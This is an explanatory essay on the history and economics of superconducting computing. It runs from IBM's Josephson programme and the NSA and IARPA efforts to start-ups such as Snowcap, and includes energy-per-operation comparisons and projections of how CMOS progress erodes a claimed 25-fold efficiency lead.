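IBM had already dropped one superconducting switch, the cryotron, before it took up the Josephson junction. A cryotron is a straight superconducting wire with a second wire coiled around it, and a small change in the coil's current stops the straight wire from superconducting. By 1961 General Electric had a working cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon ones (Mody, *Between research and development*, 2016). General Electric and most of its competitors gave up on cryotrons within about a year, because silicon circuits suited mass production and worked at room temperature.

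In the mid-1960s Juri Matisoo of IBM made a Josephson junction that switched in less than a nanosecond, and the company built a programme around it. At its peak in the early 1980s the programme employed about 125 people and cost $20 million a year. The National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted to break Soviet codes faster, paid about a quarter. The programme was meant to increase computing speed rather than reduce electricity costs. *On the Road Towards Superconductor Computers* (Dorojevets, Strukov and colleagues, 2004) gives the target clock rate as about 1 gigahertz.

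In 1980 IBM asked a committee to compare Josephson technology with silicon as it might be 15 years later. The committee thought a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that gave off the same heat. A senior silicon specialist thought it would be at most three times as fast. Twelve of the 15 members of a later task force voted to cancel the programme, but it got a new director and two more years. A second comparison was less favourable to Josephson technology, and IBM ended the work on 23 September 1983. By then it had made experimental chips and was building and testing a signal processor.

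Three of the problems were physical:

- IBM's gates needed resetting at the end of every clock cycle, and occasionally one failed to reset. Making this rarer meant running the circuits more slowly.
- The junctions contained lead, which can form bumps and whiskers when it cools and warms again, and these can short-circuit the junction. In 1978 Physics Today reported that some devices had survived about 100 such cycles, but IBM did not know how 10,000 devices would behave.
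- The memory cells were hard to shrink.

According to a 1986 report in Physics Today, IBM said it stopped its superconducting computer project because a cache memory was difficult to design and semiconductors were improving rapidly. Veterans of the project still disagree about which problem was decisive. The director who took over for the last two years suspected that poor management was also to blame.

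Engineers have since solved the first two problems. A Japanese government project from 1981 to 1989 replaced the lead with niobium, and later RSFQ gates reset themselves. The Japanese project still produced only small processors and memories, and Mody says it ended, like IBM's, because silicon had improved too fast to catch up with.

### A petaflop by 2004

The next large American effort was a design study for a computer that would run at a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sterling and Bergman (1999), in *A Design Analysis of a Hybrid Technology Multithreaded Architecture*, expected conventional chips to reach that speed between 2010 and 2015. They thought a machine with 4,096 superconducting processors could reach it as early as 2004, and that its logic would use about a hundredth as much power as conventional logic, including refrigeration.

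That hundredfold saving assumed that a gate would use 0.1 microwatts at 100 gigahertz, or 1 attojoule per clock cycle. The next chip, an 8-bit processor called FLUX-1, was much less efficient. It had 63,107 junctions, drew about 9.5 milliwatts and had a target speed of 20 gigahertz. Assuming ten junctions per gate, that is 1.5 microwatts per gate, or 75 attojoules per cycle. The chip's extra energy use alone would have eliminated most of the hundredfold saving, regardless of how well the refrigerator worked.

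FLUX-1 also tested whether such chips could work at all. Sponsors were reluctant to commit several hundred million dollars to a petaflop prototype until someone demonstrated a small superconducting microprocessor. In 2000 the most complex superconducting chips had a few thousand junctions, while the petaflop design needed several million per chip. The first FLUX-1 chips needed 6.9 amps, which forced a redesign of their power connections, and made too many errors to test fully. A revised version did better, but the largest block for which Dorojevets and colleagues report reproducible tests handled a single bit. The project ended in 2002 without a complete working processor.

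Memory was also a problem for COOL-0, the superconducting part of the petaflop machine, because its processors would have been almost 1,000 times as fast as the room-temperature memory supplying them. The plan was for each processor to switch between many tasks while it waited for data. This hides the delay but does not reduce the energy needed to move the data.

### The 2005 assessment and the 2012 review

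The National Security Agency's *Superconducting Technology Assessment* (2005) examined whether RSFQ could replace CMOS in the fastest computers. Its expert panel proposed spending $372 million to $437 million over five years to produce a processor with about a million gates, running at 50 gigahertz, by 2010. In its covering letter, the agency said there were "no significant outstanding research issues", although the panel noted that memory was known as the technology's critical weakness. The panel also warned that private companies had no financial reason to develop the technology. In 2016 the best test chips had 144,000 junctions, perhaps a seventieth of what a million gates would need.

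The assessment also describes a Japanese proposal from 2004 for a 1.6-petaflop machine. It would have given off 18 kilowatts of heat at 4.2 K and needed a 12-megawatt refrigerator, so its specific power, S, was about 670. It would have released 22 times as much heat per petaflop as the COOL-0 design. By November 2012, before the Japanese project was due to finish, the American CMOS supercomputer Titan was 11 times as fast as the proposed machine on two-thirds of the power.

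In 2012 a group of scientists who advise the American government reviewed the subject for the NSA. One of them, Richard Garwin, had run IBM's cryotron programme half a century earlier. Eardley, Garwin and colleagues (2012), in *Superconducting Computing*, advised against building a petaflop-scale superconducting processor. Their comparison of single switches, with an S of about 300, shows why:

| Switch | Energy, cooling included |
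|---|---|
| Superconducting | 30 aJ |
| CMOS in production in 2012 | 100 aJ |
| CMOS as the industry then projected it | 18 aJ |

The superconducting switch's threefold energy advantage would become a disadvantage, and there was little room to improve the switch. They calculated that thermal noise sets a minimum of 0.06 attojoules for this kind of switch, or 18 attojoules after cooling, so even the best possible version would only match its competitor.

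The projection may have been too optimistic about silicon. Fourteen years later, Blackburn's figure for a modern transistor is still about 100 attojoules, although the two estimates may include different amounts of wiring. Eardley and colleagues also found that superconductors use far less energy to move data. Sending a bit along a millimetre of wire took 100 femtojoules in CMOS and less than 1 in a superconductor. They recommended more research on superconducting wires, and on CMOS at 77 K, which DARPA later took up.

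### IARPA's cryogenic programme

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, tried again with the Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) programme. IARPA's *Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3) Program* describes a plan to spend three years on components and two on a small working computer. IARPA's *Cryogenic Computing Complexity (C3)* lists IBM, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN as the main contractors.

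In June 2016, the programme's manager, Marc Manheimer, described its progress in slides for NIST's *National Strategic Computing Initiative Seminar Program*. He compared the Titan supercomputer with a superconducting machine that would do 20 petaflops on 80 kilowatts, including cooling, and have 5 petabytes of memory. The programme's own goals were much smaller. Its first phase was to end with a 1,024-bit memory chip, and the final computer was to have about 270 megabytes of memory.

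According to Manheimer, no commercial factory could make circuits of the required complexity, so IARPA was paying to upgrade a laboratory's production line, where poor cleaning was damaging some junctions. He added that designers lacked software tools and that the design rules changed with every improvement in manufacturing. He joked that the best test chips were by then "only four orders of magnitude behind CMOS". The gap has since grown, and an H100 GPU has about 80,000 times as many transistors as the largest superconducting logic circuit has junctions.

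None of the published results described here is for a complete computer of the kind C3 planned. Manheimer's comparison is also dated. The table gives the wall-plug energy per operation for the paper designs and two existing CMOS machines. COOL-0 assumes an S of 300, and KAIROS is the efficient supercomputer used earlier as a benchmark for quantum computers.

| Machine | Status | Energy per operation |
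|---|---|---|
| COOL-0, superconducting part only | Design, late 1990s | 150 pJ |
| Japanese petaflop machine, refrigerator only | Proposal, 2004 | 7,500 pJ |
| Titan | In service by 2012 | 470 pJ |
| C3 concept machine | Concept, 2016 | 4 pJ |
| KAIROS | In service | 14 pJ |

C3's concept machine would have been about 117 times as efficient as Titan but would be only three or four times as efficient as KAIROS. CMOS supercomputers therefore became about 34 times as efficient while the superconducting machine remained a concept. That is five doublings in at most 14 years, close to the rate the International Energy Agency reports for AI chips.

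NIST's *NSCI Seminar*, an announcement of Manheimer's talk, attributes the failure of every earlier effort to technical limits and overwhelming competition from semiconductors. Both explanations fit the record, and they are connected, because silicon improved during the years it took to solve each physical problem.

### Where companies and governments stand

Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in June 2025. Its founders include Anna and Quentin Herr, whose circuits at Northrop Grumman and machine designs at imec appear in earlier sections. The company believes its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, even after counting the energy used for cooling, according to Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips*. Reuters cites no measurement to support this forecast. Snowcap planned its first basic chip for the end of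 2026, with full systems later.

In *Snowcap raises $23m for super cooled computing*, Flaherty takes the figure to mean that a 1,200-watt GPU could run on 48 watts, alongside a cooling system that draws about 100 watts. This can't be right if the chip gives off 48 watts at 4.5 K, because even a perfect refrigerator would need about 3,200 watts to remove that heat, more than the original GPU uses. If the whole system drew 48 watts with an S of 300, the chip could give off only 0.16 watts.

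The total energy saving also depends on whether the 25-fold gain is for chips or for complete systems. A complete system could reach 25 only if the parts that stay warm accounted for less than 4% of the original energy use. If the gain covers only the cold parts, and the warm parts accounted for a tenth of the original energy use, the system's net gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/25), or about 7.

On 1 December 2026 Great Sky announced a partnership with imec, which invested an undisclosed amount in the start-up. The two will design proof-of-concept chips that combine superconducting circuits with ordinary CMOS, using imec's process for 300-millimetre wafers, the size that modern chip factories use. Great Sky's neural hardware uses single photons to send signals, like the design that its founder, Jeff Shainline, analysed with Primavera. Great Sky has made several test chips and tried its technology on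 fusion data, but the announcement gives no figure for energy use. The CMOS on these chips will need careful design to limit the heat it gives off at 4 K.

In the United States, Great Sky is part of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for using AI in science. DARPA's low-temperature logic programme focuses on CMOS at 77 K. A Japanese programme that Manheimer described in 2016 aimed for an 8-bit adiabatic processor with about 25,000 junctions. The closest published result is the 4-bit MANA, which has 21,460 junctions. According to Communications of the ACM, China announced a five-year, $145 million effort to make superconducting computers by 2022. The same article quotes American specialists who considered China's manufacturing somewhat behind. That date has passed, and the largest logic circuit on record in any country still has fewer than a million junctions.

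### Have the old obstacles gone?

Supporters argue that this attempt is different. Snowcap told Flaherty that it had solved the problems of scaling, factory compatibility, design software and system architecture. Imec's process uses niobium titanium nitride instead of plain niobium. SLAC's *Anna Herr, Ph.D* credits Herr with pioneering 28-nanometre superconducting manufacturing. Imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* adds that superconducting chips give off so little heat that designers can stack them directly, which shortens the connections between them.

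Blackburn makes a similar case for adiabatic logic. She argues that energy now limits computing, CMOS is improving more slowly, fabrication has matured, and suitable refrigerators exist. In her models, a 100-fold advantage for one switch shrank to a fivefold saving for an array of multipliers, compared with an otherwise identical CMOS design, because main memory used most of the energy. Redesigning the on-chip memory around the new logic raised the saving to at least 15.7-fold for the prompt-processing stage of GPT-3, a large language model. She sees a path to savings of up to 88-fold on present AI work, but nobody has built any of these systems.

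Quantum computing may also be an easier first market for superconducting logic. Quantum computers already have refrigerators, so the logic would only have to beat other cold electronics. DeBenedictis (2022) says Josephson electronics failed to thrive because they need cryogenic operation, and notes that investors preferred quantum computing. But he also argues that larger quantum computers will depend on cutting the heat from their conventional electronics. Snowcap Compute lists quantum computing among its markets, alongside AI.

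The new factories and tools address much of Manheimer's list. Memory remains a problem because imec's projected Josephson memory is far less dense than ordinary SRAM, and DRAM at 77 K needs a lot of electricity for cooling.

### How quickly a 25-fold lead shrinks

Suppose Snowcap's estimate was correct for June 2025, and the efficiency of conventional AI chips keeps doubling every d years. After t years the remaining lead is

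25/2<sup>t/d</sup>

At the recent rate, d is between 2.5 and 3.

| Start of volume production | Lead if CMOS doubles every 3 years | Lead if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 25 | 25 |
| December 2026 | 18 | 16 |
| June 2030 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| June 2035 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

The lead would disappear after 12 to 14 years, between 2037 and 2039. Snowcap has not given a date for volume production. IBM worked for nearly 20 years without reaching a product, but Snowcap starts with far better manufacturing than IBM had.

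CMOS may not keep improving at this pace. If progress stopped at the fourfold improvement on Rubin that William Dally of NVIDIA expected, a 16- to 18-fold lead would level off at about fourfold. Snowcap could also improve its design before production, although the 25-fold figure already describes a chip that has not been built.

### Slow adoption and growing use

Even a successful technology would have little effect on total electricity demand at first. Suppose superconducting machines have a net gain of 10 and take over work that accounts for a tenth of AI's electricity. The total falls to

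0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91

of what it was, a saving of 9%. A perfect machine that used no electricity would save 10%, so at this stage the share of work matters much more than the gain. If the electricity use of AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, the increase would cancel a 9% saving in less than three months.

Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Its strength would depend on what limits use. If electricity made up a fifth of the cost of running AI and nothing else changed, using a tenth of the electricity would lower the total cost by only 18%. AI use would have to grow tenfold to cancel the electricity saving, and an 18% price cut is unlikely to cause that.

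The result is different where a site can't get more power. An operator who gave a tenth of its electricity to machines with a net gain of 10 could do 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as much computing, but would still use all the available power. Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive who led the investment in Snowcap, told Reuters that power availability now limits many data centres. Manheimer made the same case for superconducting computers in his 2016 slides for IARPA, under the heading "Our appetite for computing is unlimited!" Snowcap's chief executive, Michael Lafferty, told Reuters that performance matters more for sales than power efficiency does.
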